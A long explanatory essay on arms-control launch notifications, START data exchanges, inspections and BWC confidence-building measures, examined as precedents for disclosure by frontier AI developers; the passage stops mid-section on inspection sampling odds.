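# Arms-control notifications and data exchanges as precedents for disclosure by AI developers

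## What declarations, notifications and inspections are

In arms control, a declaration is a statement that a party makes about its own activities, facilities or holdings under an agreement or a law. Rival states began to exchange declarations during the Cold War because each had trouble seeing what the other was doing. A government that does not know how far a rival has got with a weapon tends to assume the worst and hurry, because underestimating the rival looks more dangerous than overestimating it. The rival sees this and does the same. Officers who see an unexplained missile on radar face a similar problem, with only minutes to decide whether it is a test. Declarations can replace some of this guesswork with information, but only if the receiver has reason to believe them, and rivals often have reasons to mislead each other.

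Governments and researchers now ask for something similar from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Outsiders see little of that work before a release, and the worry is that each company will skimp on testing because it overestimates its rivals' progress. The comparison with arms control dates from about 2021, when *AI and International Stability*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed such measures for military AI. From 2023, other proposals extended the idea to companies. CNAS worried that armed forces would field badly tested systems for fear that others would deploy first. It saw similar pressure in commerce, where the wish to beat competitors to market seems to have added to the risk of accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots. The same worry therefore applies fairly naturally to AI companies, but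 it is much less obvious that the same measures would work for them.

### Kinds of declaration and ways of checking them

A *notification* is a declaration about one event or change, which a party sends by a deadline before or after it happens. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* contains a typical example from START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their long-range nuclear forces. A party that planned to count fewer warheads on the missiles at one of its bases had to notify the other at least 30 days ahead, giving the missile type, the new number, the date and the base.

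A *data exchange* is a periodic swap of full inventories, which the parties update through notifications. In 1994, for instance, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that their countries would exchange quarterly descriptions of their strategic forces and of the weapons they planned to deactivate or eliminate. According to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012), this exchange supplemented START for fifteen years.

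An inventory is *correct* if what the party declared is true, and *complete* if it leaves out nothing the party had to declare. Inspectors can test correctness at a declared missile base by counting the missiles. Completeness is harder to test because there could be undeclared missiles anywhere the inspectors haven't visited.

Both kinds of message travel through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices in Washington and Moscow that began work in 1988. Most of the messages are routine. In its first nine months, the American center exchanged 1,800 messages with its Soviet counterpart, almost all of them under one treaty on shorter-range missiles. By 2012 it handled messages for 13 agreements and more than 55 foreign governments.

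Declarations and notifications can be checked in several ways. *National technical means* are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, which it uses to observe another state without that state's help. An American early-warning satellite that detects the heat of a Russian missile launch is an example. *On-site inspection* means sending people to look. In March 2009, for example, American inspectors examined Ukrainian military hardware under the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe. *Intrusive verification* is any checking that needs access inside the other party's sites, records or equipment. Hosts who accept it often insist on *managed access*, meaning agreed limits that let them protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

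*Verification* is broader than any of these methods. It means collecting evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, and judging that evidence. For example, an analyst might compare a declared count of missiles with satellite photographs and an inspector's count, and conclude that the other side is within its limit. Inspections don't replace declarations, because inspectors need them to know where to go and what number to expect. Inspections may even make declarations more useful, since a party that expects an inspection has a reason to prepare its declaration carefully.

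A declaration can also make the recipient's own sensors more useful. Under START the parties gave each other access to telemetry, the measurements (speed, acceleration, the performance of each stage) that a missile broadcasts during a test flight. Each side announced the radio frequencies in advance and stated whether it would encrypt the signal, which the treaty allowed only in a few cases (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, *Mitigating Miscalculation*, 2026). The other side could then listen in and know what it was hearing.

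### Where confidence-building measures fit

The remaining term, *confidence-building measure* (CBM), is the hardest to define. In its narrow sense, it is a step meant to reduce suspicion without limiting or verifying anything, and it is often voluntary or only politically binding. A standard example is the yearly reports on laboratories that states submit under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons.

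Diplomats have used the term "confidence-building measure" (CBM) loosely. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the term's diplomatic use to 1975, when 35 states agreed at Helsinki to voluntarily exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and let others observe them. A successor agreement reached in Stockholm in 1986 contained CBMs that the parties could verify, and the Vienna Document of 1990 included on-site inspections. The UN's own list of military CBMs now has one category for "observation and verification measures" and another for constraints on what armed forces may do.

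A confidence-building measure does not have to be voluntary. The United States proposed the 1988 agreement on missile launch notices "as a confidence-building measure", according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, but the agreement is binding, and a party can leave only on twelve months' written notice. The same measure can be both a notification and a confidence-building measure, because "notification" describes its form and "confidence-building" describes its aim.

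Analysts disagree about what follows from this overlap. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), one of Richard Guthrie's reports on BWC meetings, records that some analysts treat confidence-building and verification as separate activities, with confidence-building usually less formal and verification legally binding, while many others place them on a continuum. The choice affects how negotiators spend their time. In the BWC talks, some states regard voluntary transparency exercises as a distraction from negotiating formal verification, while others see them as trials of methods that a future verification system might use.

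Both positions have some merit. The idea of a continuum is supported by the fact that anyone designing either kind of measure must work out what states need to know about each other, and a reporting form can gradually gain enough detail to become useful evidence. But someone has to grant a right to check the reports, however detailed the forms become. CBW Events notes broad agreement that the BWC reports contain too little detail to use in assessing compliance, and even with more detail, the reader would have no way to find out whether a report was true.

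### What a false declaration costs

How much a lie in a declaration matters depends on how the receiver uses it. Declarations have at least three uses, and much of the disagreement about whether unchecked declarations are worth having seems to come from failing to distinguish these uses.

One purpose of a notification is to prevent a false alarm. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American forces moved to their highest alert level, which Russian officers could easily have misread. The Deputy Secretary of State had the risk reduction center tell Moscow that the alert was due to a national emergency and was not directed at Russia. No agreement required the message, but Washington badly wanted Moscow to believe it, and Moscow had good reason to hope it was true.

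A missing launch notice can cause a false alarm, which is especially dangerous when nuclear weapons are involved. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an attack by American submarine-launched missiles. A deliberately false notice would be worse, since it could present an attack as a test. Alberque and colleagues raise a version of this worry about India and Pakistan, whose agreement allows several launches within one announced window, so either side could fear that the other will combine a test with a surprise attack. A false notice might make the receiver hesitate, but its radars would still show several missiles heading outside the announced impact area, which would reveal the attack. For this purpose, then, a declaration can be useful even when the receiver has limited trust in the party making it.

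Declarations can also support a limit on weapons. CNAS distinguishes confidence-building from arms control proper, in which states agree to forgo certain weapons or ways of using them. If two states agree to keep no more than a certain number of missiles, each needs a count of what the other has, starting with the declared inventory. A false declaration would leave the state that relied on it militarily weaker, because it would hold back while the other did not. CNAS makes the same point about codes of conduct for military AI. A country that cut its investment because it believed its adversaries were following the code would be vulnerable if they cheated.

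The more weapons a state hides, the more its false declaration harms the receiver. If a state declares a thousand missiles and hides another ten, the military balance hardly changes, but if it hides five hundred, the receiver has a serious problem. A receiver can therefore tolerate some error in an inventory, provided that it has a good chance of discovering large-scale cheating in time to respond.

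The third use is to show that a party is keeping a ban. Here that tolerance mostly disappears, because the permitted number is zero and one hidden laboratory may be the entire violation. The method of deception also differs, since a state with a secret biological weapons program need not falsify anything about its vaccine plants. It only has to leave one building out of an otherwise accurate report. The receiver, meanwhile, has itself given up the weapon and may have neglected its defenses because it believed the report. It needed assurance that the report was complete, and a list of lawful facilities offers very little of that.

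It would be unfair to judge the BWC reports only by this standard. *Confidence Building Measures*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives their official purpose as preventing or reducing "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and improving cooperation in peaceful biology. A state that explains why it runs a high-security laboratory helps to reduce suspicion, but this is closer to preventing a false alarm than to demonstrating compliance with the ban. It would be a mistake to take the report as evidence that no weapons program exists.

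One message can have more than one of these uses. A START notice of a test flight reassured the other side about the launch, and the telemetry details in it helped that side monitor missiles that the treaty limited.

### Four regimes compared

Puscas reports that a UN expert group on outer space suggested in 2013 that states ask two sets of questions about any confidence-building measure. The first set covers who should carry out the measure, when and how. The second covers who will be able to confirm that it was carried out, and what they would need to see. The regimes below differ most in their answers to the second set.

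| | 1988 launch notification agreement | START data exchanges | Open Skies | BWC confidence-building measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is declared** | Planned date, launch area and impact area of each long-range ballistic missile launch | Numbers, types and locations of long-range nuclear forces | Shared observation instead of a written inventory: images from unarmed flights over the parties' territory | Laboratories, biodefense programs, disease outbreaks, laws, past programs, vaccine plants |
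| **To whom** | The other party, through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | The other party, through the same centers | Any party that asks for the images | The BWC's support unit at the UN; open to the public only if the state consents |
| **How often** | At least 24 hours before each launch | Every six months, with notifications in between | With each flight | Yearly, by April 15 |
| **Binding?** | Yes | Yes, while the treaties were in force | Yes | Not legally |
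| **Who can check** | The other party, with its own sensors; no inspections | The other party, with its own sensors and on-site inspections | All parties, by flying or by studying the images | Nobody has a right to inspect |
| **Status, December 2026** | In force | Ended; no treaty in force | United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 | Operating; talks on strengthening the BWC near their end |

The entry for the 1988 agreement cites an April 2025 State Department report as evidence that the agreement is legally in force. Compliance information is largely confidential, so Alberque and colleagues infer that both sides still send the notices from the lack of any accusation that either has stopped.

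The START column lists no current activity because New START, the last treaty in the line, expired in February 2026, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes. No replacement is in sight. On November 19 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement laid out no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing the risks, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

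The BWC measures are still in use, but not all member states take part. The convention now has 189 member states, and 113 submitted a report for the 2024 round. *BWC confidence building measures*, a study based on interviews with 53 experts, also lists doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate, a lack of analysis, and restricted access to many reports. A working group on strengthening the convention was still revising its draft report in late August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group is due to finish in December, and member states are expected to consider its recommendations at a review conference in 2027, according to Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026).

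## Advance notice of missile launches

The 1988 launch notification agreement is the simplest of the four regimes, and it has probably held up best. The United States and the Soviet Union both fired long-range missiles to test them, train crews and make sure old ones still worked. Any of these launches could cause a false alarm, so the agreement requires each side to announce its launches in advance.

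### The six articles

The *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1988), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, has six articles. The main duty, in Article I, is to notify the other party at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). Each party must send this notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and include the planned date, launch area and impact area. The duty covers launches in any direction, even if the missile never leaves the party's own territory.

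Under Article II, a notice stays valid for four days from the planned launch date. A party that postpones the launch within those four days, or cancels it, need not send another message. This avoids many corrections when bad weather or a faulty part delays a test, but it can leave the receiver watching for a cancelled launch.

Article III sets how precise the notice must be. For a launch at sea, the sender names only the body of water, or a "quadrant" that covers about a quarter of an ocean. Missile submarines survive by staying hidden, so giving an exact launch point would have put the sender at a considerable disadvantage and reassured the receiver only slightly more. The sender must give coordinates for the impact area but decides how large to make it. The sender need not give the hour of the launch, the type of missile or the reason for firing it.

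Article IV provides for consultations about how the agreement is working and about possible amendments. Article V says that the agreement does not affect the parties' duties under other agreements. Article VI brought the agreement into force on the day of signature, with no end date. The lack of an end date has mattered because neither government has ever had to decide whether to renew the agreement.

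### From 1971 to the Moscow summit

Seventeen years earlier, in the Accident Measures Agreement of 1971, the two governments had promised advance notice of any planned missile launch that would go beyond national territory in the direction of the other party. Tests over the open ocean in other directions needed no notice. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea added warnings to ships and aircraft three to five days ahead. These warnings mark out a danger zone but, as Alberque and colleagues point out, they don't disclose that the danger is a missile.

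SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, would have extended the duty to give notice to every ICBM or SLBM launch except tests within national territory. It never took effect, because President Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In November 1982 President Reagan proposed advance notice of all test launches of long-range and land-based intermediate-range missiles, in any direction. The Soviet government refused to consider such measures unless they were part of a final arms treaty, and by the end of 1983 the talks had stopped.

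The channel for the notices grew out of a 1983 proposal by a U.S. Senate working group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner. The group proposed risk reduction centers with broad tasks, including discussion of nuclear doctrine and close contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how the 1987 agreement gave the centers the narrower job of passing on messages that other agreements required. The American center was in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Ministry of Defense.

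This modest role has advantages. Staff at the American center translate incoming messages immediately and test the line every two hours. The two governments have settled the formats in advance and have, in effect, already authorized the messages, so no minister needs to be involved. By contrast, Alberque and colleagues report that many attempts to use the military hotline between Washington and Beijing have failed, partly because the Communist Party insists on political control over direct contact with the United States.

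By 1988 the two sides had a channel but no agreement on launch notices, because that provision was still part of the START treaty, which took three more years to finish. Their drafts of the provision were already very similar, according to a White House statement of May 31, 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988). In mid-May the Americans proposed agreeing on it separately and at once. The Soviets accepted on May 29, and the two foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow on May 31.

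### Why it needs no inspectors

Both countries watch for missile launches anyway, because they would need to know about a real attack. If one launches a missile without giving notice, the other's early-warning satellites and radars will normally detect it. These systems can also show whether a missile came from the announced area and is heading for the announced impact area. Because a missile launch is very hard to hide, the receiver can check both that the notices are accurate and that none are missing.

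The sender also has good reason to be honest, because a receiver that mistook a test for an attack might fire back. The drawback of giving notice is small by comparison. The other side learns when to have its ships and aircraft in place to observe the test, which Alberque and colleagues suggest may be one reason China has avoided a launch agreement with the United States.

A short calculation shows how much a notice can change the reading of a launch. The numbers are invented. Suppose that during a crisis, officers think there is a 1 in 100 chance that any launch they detect is an attack. Suppose also that a matching notice precedes 99 of every 100 tests, and that an attacker would send a false one 10 times in 100. Then 10,000 detected launches would divide up like this:

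| | Matching notice | No notice | All launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests** | 9,801 | 99 | 9,900 |
| **Attacks** | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| **Chance that a launch is an attack** | about 0.1% | about 48% | 1% |

A matching notice cuts the chance that a launch is an attack from 1% to 10 in 9,811, or about 0.1%. Without a notice, the chance rises to 90 in 189, or almost half. So once both sides send notices reliably, an unannounced launch is much more alarming than it would be if nobody sent them. The system makes ordinary tests safer, but it also makes it more dangerous to forget to send a notice or to lose one on the way.

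The benefit depends on attackers sending notices less often than testers do. If attackers sent them just as reliably, 99 of the 100 attacks would come with a notice, and the chance of an attack after a notice would be 99 in 9,900, which is still 1%. The officers would therefore learn nothing from a notice.

A government planning a surprise attack would have an obvious reason to announce its first missile as a test and fire it within the four-day window. Radar would usually reveal the deception once the missile left the expected path, but a missile could do harm without leaving it. Russian officers have worried, for example, about a single nuclear explosion at high altitude that would blind their radars just before the main attack. A notice can make the receiver calmer about a launch that looks like the announced test, but it cannot rule out such an attack, so the receiver still has to watch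 for what comes next.

Notices also cannot prevent false alarms when nothing has been launched. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet early-warning system mistakenly showed five missiles coming from the United States, and one officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided against raising the alert. The United States could not have sent notice of missiles it had not launched, so a false alarm of this kind always falls in the table's "no notice" column, where it looks most like an attack.

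### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from Norway's northern coast to study the northern lights. Russian officers mistook it for an American attack. The rocket was larger than those usually launched from there and climbed to about 1,450 kilometers.

Norway's foreign ministry had written to the embassies in Oslo on December 21, announcing the launch of three scientific rockets on unspecified mornings between January 15 and February 10. The scientists had notified thirty countries, including Russia, according to a history page by EUCOM, the U.S. military command for Europe. But the news didn't reach the radar crews. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the notice went to the Russian Foreign Ministry and, for reasons still unknown, never got to the Ministry of Defense. Alternatively, the notice may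 have gotten through, and officials may have assumed it was for another small rocket like the hundreds Norway had already launched.

Accounts differ on how dangerous the incident was. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) presents both Western and Russian views. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", and President Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, rated the danger 3 out of 10. He thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, and plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He says Russian forces were not set up to launch in response to a single missile, and that standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil.

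Podvig's version seems more likely, at least on how close anyone came to launching. It draws on how the warning system worked and on people who knew the system, and several Russians had reasons to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya had made the army look weak, and the branch that ran the early-warning system was trying to avoid being taken over by the missile forces. Still, nearly all the accounts agree that the warning system misread the rocket and that the people who needed the notice didn't have it. The crews were in the situation shown in the "no notice" column of the table, even though Norway had given notice as it was supposed to.

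Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the notice would have reached the right people if Norway and Russia had sent it through the Russian risk reduction center. This is plausible, because the center sits inside the Ministry of Defense and exists to pass on such messages. The 1988 agreement didn't require them to do so, since Norway was not a party and a research rocket is not a strategic missile. But a better channel might not have been enough. Norway's notice gave a launch window of almost four weeks, compared with four days under the 1988 agreement, and a duty officer may pay little attention to a notice that covers such a long period.

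### How well the agreement has worked

Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since the 1988 agreement took effect, but most of the record is confidential. The director of the American center gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov message counts by agreement for 2017 to 2022, and even these don't list the 1988 agreement's notices separately. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many notices arrived late or gave the wrong area.

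They can be more confident that neither side has stopped sending them. The lack of accusations is fairly good evidence, because Washington and Moscow have often publicly accused each other of breaking other commitments, including a less formal one on launch notices.

The war in Ukraine has been the hardest test so far. In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, which had its own system of notifications, but said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. That October its foreign ministry said it was still doing so. The Americans had not been willing to rely on notices alone. When President Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a special footing at the start of the invasion, the United States postponed an ICBM test, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov. This was sensible, because when the other side already thinks an attack is fairly likely, even a trusted notice may leave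 too much doubt to justify a routine test.

In November 2024 Russia also notified the United States before it fired an Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement covers only ICBMs and SLBMs, so it probably didn't require notice for the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile. The United States needed to know that the missile was not aimed at it, and a notice can be useful for that even when the launch is an attack on a third country rather than a test.

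New START expired in February 2026, but the launch notices appear to have continued. In August the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia sends them to the United States on a mutual basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). In November the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that Russian officials had reiterated their commitment to the notices. These are Russia's statements about its own conduct, but the United States has not contradicted them.

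The benefit of the notices is hard to measure because nuclear wars are so rare. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the centers have reduced the risk of miscalculation, but they concede that there is little public evidence that the centers are the reason no accidental escalation has occurred.

### More ambitious schemes

The 1995 scare added to interest in a more ambitious system. In June 2000 the two governments agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where Americans and Russians would work together around the clock and share what their early-warning systems detected. They planned for 16 Americans and 19 Russians, plus 62 Russian support staff. The center would have started with ICBMs and SLBMs and eventually covered any ballistic missile that flew farther, or rose higher, than 500 kilometers. It could have helped with the problem Petrov faced, because a crew that saw five missiles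 on its screens could have checked whether the other side's sensors had detected them too.

A second agreement, in December 2000, added notices before and after launches, including launches of space rockets. The first notice had to arrive between 24 hours and 30 days before a four-day launch window, and the second within 48 hours after the launch. A single notice could cover several missiles.

Neither scheme went into operation. According to Alberque and colleagues, the Bush administration gave priority to missile defense, while the two sides argued about funding, liability and taxes. Russia refused to carry out the notification agreement as long as the United States went ahead with its missile defense plans in Europe. Talks continued under President Obama, but the two sides gave up after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

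Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states tend to last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. The history fits this, but the sample is small, and the dispute over missile defense might have blocked a modest scheme too. Still, the size of the plan gave the parties more to disagree about. A joint center needs a building, a budget and rules on who pays if something goes wrong, whereas the 1988 agreement could use an existing message link.

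### The Hague Code of Conduct

The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct is meant to extend launch notices worldwide. It is a political commitment, not a treaty. Subscribing states promise to declare their ballistic missile and space rocket programs each year and to give notice before each launch, including the general class of the vehicle, the launch window, the launch area and the direction. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the Code has no inspections or penalties.

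The Hague Code of Conduct (HCoC) has 145 subscribers, up from 93 at the start, according to nonproliferation.eu's *About HCoC*. Alberque and colleagues give both 145 and 154, but 154 looks like a slip. NTI records Qatar as the 145th subscriber in March 2024, and 41 governments used the same number in a joint statement in August 2026. China, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and Israel have not subscribed.

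The Code is vaguer than the 1988 agreement. It sets no clear deadline and does not firmly define the missiles and rockets it covers, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). Liang (2026) reports in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* that subscribers have discussed and recommended a 24-hour standard only in private. Some accounts mistakenly give this standard as the rule.

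The Code's record is also worse. Russia began sending notices under it in 2004 and suspended them in 2008, complaining among other things that the United States was not complying. The United States had been waiting for the bilateral system planned in 2000, which never began operating. It started sending notices under the Code in June 2010, partly to encourage Russia to resume. The American center sent 114 messages under the Code in 2022, up from 46 in 2017. Because the notices are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how fully either country complies.

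### Notices in Asia

India and Pakistan signed their own agreement in 2005. Each must give at least 72 hours' notice of a five-day window in which it will test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. Unlike the 1988 agreement, this one also restricts the tests. Each country must keep its launch sites and flight paths at least 40 kilometers from the border and the line that divides Kashmir, and its missiles must land at least 75 kilometers from them. These limits partly make up for the weakness of a notice, because a country that sends a missile toward the border violates the agreement whatever was in the notice, and the other side can see this on radar.

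The Congressional Research Service lists the agreement as still in operation in November 2026. But Alberque and colleagues call compliance spotty, and each side has complained that the other failed to announce launches. The agreement also does not cover cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometers into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. India could not have given advance notice of an accident, but it had hotlines it could have used at once. It acknowledged the launch at a press conference 48 hours later, and some Pakistani leaders still maintain that it was deliberate.

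China and Russia have had a launch notification agreement since 2009, and it now runs until December 2030. It covers launches of missiles with a range above 2,000 kilometers, but only in certain directions, roughly those towards the other country. Each side may also skip the advance notice for two launches a year. This makes the agreement easier to accept but less informative, because an unannounced launch might be one of the permitted exceptions.

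China has no such agreement with the United States. In September 2024, it fired an ICBM into the Pacific for the first time since 1980 and told several governments beforehand, including the American one. *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* (Rodgers, Lin and Li, 2026) puts the notice at less than 24 hours. On July 6, 2026, China tested a submarine-launched missile in the Pacific, giving Australia about 23 hours' notice but the United States and Japan only a few hours.

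The United States and 40 other governments responded in August by calling for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. They argued in the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Latvian Foreign Ministry, 2026) that regular notices don't constrain any country's military development. China's ambassador rejected the statement as political and said his country's earlier notices had been voluntary and did not bind it. An American proposal for launch notices among the five recognized nuclear powers has not won consensus either.

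Voluntary notices like China's reassure the governments that receive them about the launch in question, but do little to help them interpret the next one. China often tests long-range missiles over its own territory without telling anyone, so an American officer who sees an unannounced Chinese launch can't conclude much from the lack of notice.

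## Exchanging inventories of nuclear forces under START

The United States and Russia exchanged inventories of their nuclear forces for most of the years from 1994 to 2023, under START I and its successor, New START, and sent inspectors to check them. These inventories covered hundreds of missiles that mostly stayed where they were, with their warheads out of sight, whereas a launch notice covers one event that the other side's sensors would probably detect anyway. Parts of the system stopped operating at different times from 2020 onward, so the record gives some idea of how much each part contributed.

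### Two ways of counting warheads

The 1991 START I treaty was in force from December 1994 to December 2009, and New START from February 5, 2011 to February 5, 2026. Under both, each side gave the other a full inventory, updated it every six months and reported most changes within five days. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) describes New START's system as less costly and complex than START I's. The two treaties differed most in how they counted warheads.

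START I counted every deployed missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads. If that number was ten, 50 missiles counted as 500 warheads, even if some carried only four. The other side could count the launchers from space and multiply. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that this gave an upper limit on deployed warheads but not necessarily the actual number.

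New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile. A reentry vehicle is the casing that protects a single warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The new rule gave a more accurate count, but one that was harder for the other side to check from outside, which mattered a great deal once inspections stopped. Satellites alone can't show how many reentry vehicles are under a missile's nose cone.

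Bombers were an exception because neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on them from day to day, and an actual count would have been zero. The parties instead agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20. A declaration could therefore be correct under the treaty and still greatly understate what the bomber force could deliver.

### The database and its updates

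Each side had 45 days after New START took effect to provide its first inventory, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the U.S. government wrote for the Senate. The inventory listed the numbers, types, locations and technical characteristics of missiles, launchers and bombers, along with related bases, storage sites and factories. Receiving the data did not commit the other side to agreeing with it. Figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* imply that the United States started with 1,800 deployed warheads and Russia with 1,537.

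After the initial exchange under New START, each side sent a complete new inventory twice a year, with figures for the start of March and September. In between, the parties sent notifications of movements, flight tests, inspections and new types of weapon, among other things. The U.S. State Department's *The New START Treaty* (slides, 2012) counts 43 types of notification. In the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026), arms-control specialist Edward Ifft estimates that the full data would fill about 100 pages and that the two sides exchanged roughly 2,000 notifications a year.

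A party had to report within five days that a missile had moved or come off its launcher, but it gave warhead totals only in the six-monthly update. Between updates, it could add or remove warheads without notifying the other party. By August, the other party therefore had only the March figure, adjusted for whatever it could infer from missile movements.

The two governments gave each other detailed inventories but treated nearly all of this information as classified. The treaty allowed them to publish only the aggregate numbers, so the public could see whether the declared totals were under the limits but could not check how they were calculated.

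### Following one missile through the records

Every missile and bomber had a *unique identifier*, a combination of letters and numbers that its owner could not reuse. The standard message for reporting a change, in a format that the U.S. Department of Defense has published, included the identifier, the place, the date, the change in the number of items and the new total. Anyone who kept the earlier messages could therefore check each new total against the previous total and the reported change.

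Consider an imaginary Russian missile with the identifier 417. It runs on solid fuel, and Russia built it after the treaty took effect.

| Event | What Russia had to send | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Missile 417 leaves the factory | A notice at least 48 hours ahead, with its type and identifier | Satellite images of the factory |
| Crews load it into a silo at base A | A notice within five days that the missile and its launcher are now deployed | Base A's totals in the next six-monthly update |
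| Crews take it out for maintenance | A notice within five days that both are now non-deployed | Inspectors at base A who find 417 still in its silo |
| It travels to storage site B | A notice within five days, with the new location; the journey may last no more than 30 days | Site B's total, which should rise by one as base A's falls |
| American inspectors visit site B | A declaration of what is there | The identifiers that the inspectors read on the missiles |

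Suppose Russia wanted to keep missile 417 ready to fire but declare it in storage at site B, so that it would not count towards the limit on deployed missiles. Inspectors at site B might ask to see 417. Russia could paint that number on another missile and show them that one, but the substitute would then be missing from its own declared location. Russia would have to send a false notification about the substitute too, and perhaps use another missile to cover for it. Each extra falsehood would give the United States another chance to find a mismatch through satellite images or inspections.

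The factory notice came before the missile left, so the United States could point a satellite at the gate and watch. Most other notices came up to five days after the event, when analysts could only compare them with images they already had.

Records can be consistent but false, because a missile that never entered the database would not generate any notifications that could contradict the database. The treaty addressed this partly by starting the record at the factory and by confining non-deployed missiles to specified facilities. A satellite image of one anywhere else would be evidence of a violation, even if analysts did not know how many missiles there should be in total. But inspectors could visit only sites that were or had been in the database, so checks on completeness depended much more on satellites than on inspections.

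Some declared sites were also closed to inspectors. To keep inspectors out of shipyards, the parties listed submarines at their home bases even while they were being repaired elsewhere. They thought they couldn't protect sensitive equipment during a visit, and that satellites could generally track submarines anyway. This arrangement was reasonable for submarines, which are large and few, but would have been much less reasonable for small objects that are easy to hide.

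Test launches provided another check, because a missile left the inventory when its owner fired it. The other side could compare the launch notice with its own radar track and with the inventory, which should have fallen by one missile. In 2024, for instance, the United States removed six Minuteman III missiles from its inventory, three of them by test launch.

### Missile flight data

New START kept a smaller version of START I's sharing of telemetry from missile tests, although some accounts say the sharing lapsed with START I. According to the Arms Control Association, the parties shared less because New START did not limit new types of missile, so they needed less flight data to monitor the development of such missiles.

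Under New START the two sides discussed each year how many of the previous year's launches to exchange recordings for. The number had to be the same for both sides and no more than five. For 2011 they settled on one, and they exchanged the recordings on April 6, 2012. Each side also had to demonstrate its playback equipment so that the other could play the recordings. The receiver had 180 days to complain that a recording was incomplete or of poor quality, and the sender then had 60 days to respond.

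The two sides had to agree each year on the number of telemetry exchanges, so either could block them by avoiding the meeting where the number would be set. Stopping the inventories, by contrast, meant breaking a fixed deadline. No telemetry exchange took place in 2024 because Russia refused to discuss it.

### Counting warheads at the base

New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. Eight, called Type Two, were for sites that held only non-deployed weapons. The other ten, called Type One, were for bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and inspectors could check the number of warheads on a deployed missile only during these inspections.

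At the start of a Type One inspection at a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many reentry vehicles were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the host had to let them count its reentry vehicles. Because the host had to give all the figures before it knew which missile would be chosen, the inspectors might test any false figure. If they had chosen first, the host would have needed to tell the truth about only that missile.

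The procedure is also a good example of managed access. The host could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their shape, as long as the inspectors could still count them. If the host said an object on the missile was a decoy or ballast, the inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that it wasn't nuclear. The treaty limited the number of warheads, not their design, so the host could keep the design secret without weakening the check.

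The two sides carried out 328 inspections under New START. If both used their full quota for the first nine years, they would have carried out 324 by then, and the other four in the weeks before the pandemic. The total suggests that both governments thought the inspections worth the effort, and that neither often prevented the other from using its quota.

### What ten checks a year can find

Ten missiles a year is a small sample. Suppose that a country has 300 deployed missiles and has given false warhead numbers for 30 of them. The first missile that inspectors choose at random will be one of the 270 honestly declared missiles with probability 270/300. If it is, 299 missiles remain, of which 269 are honestly declared, so the probability for the second is 269/299. The probability that all ten checks miss the false declarations is

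270/300 × 269/299 × … × 261/291 ≈ 0.34

The inspectors therefore have about a 66% chance of finding at least one false declaration in a year. The same calculation for other numbers shows how much this chance depends on the scale of the cheating. The last column assumes that the false declarations continue for five years and that the inspectors make a new random choice each year.

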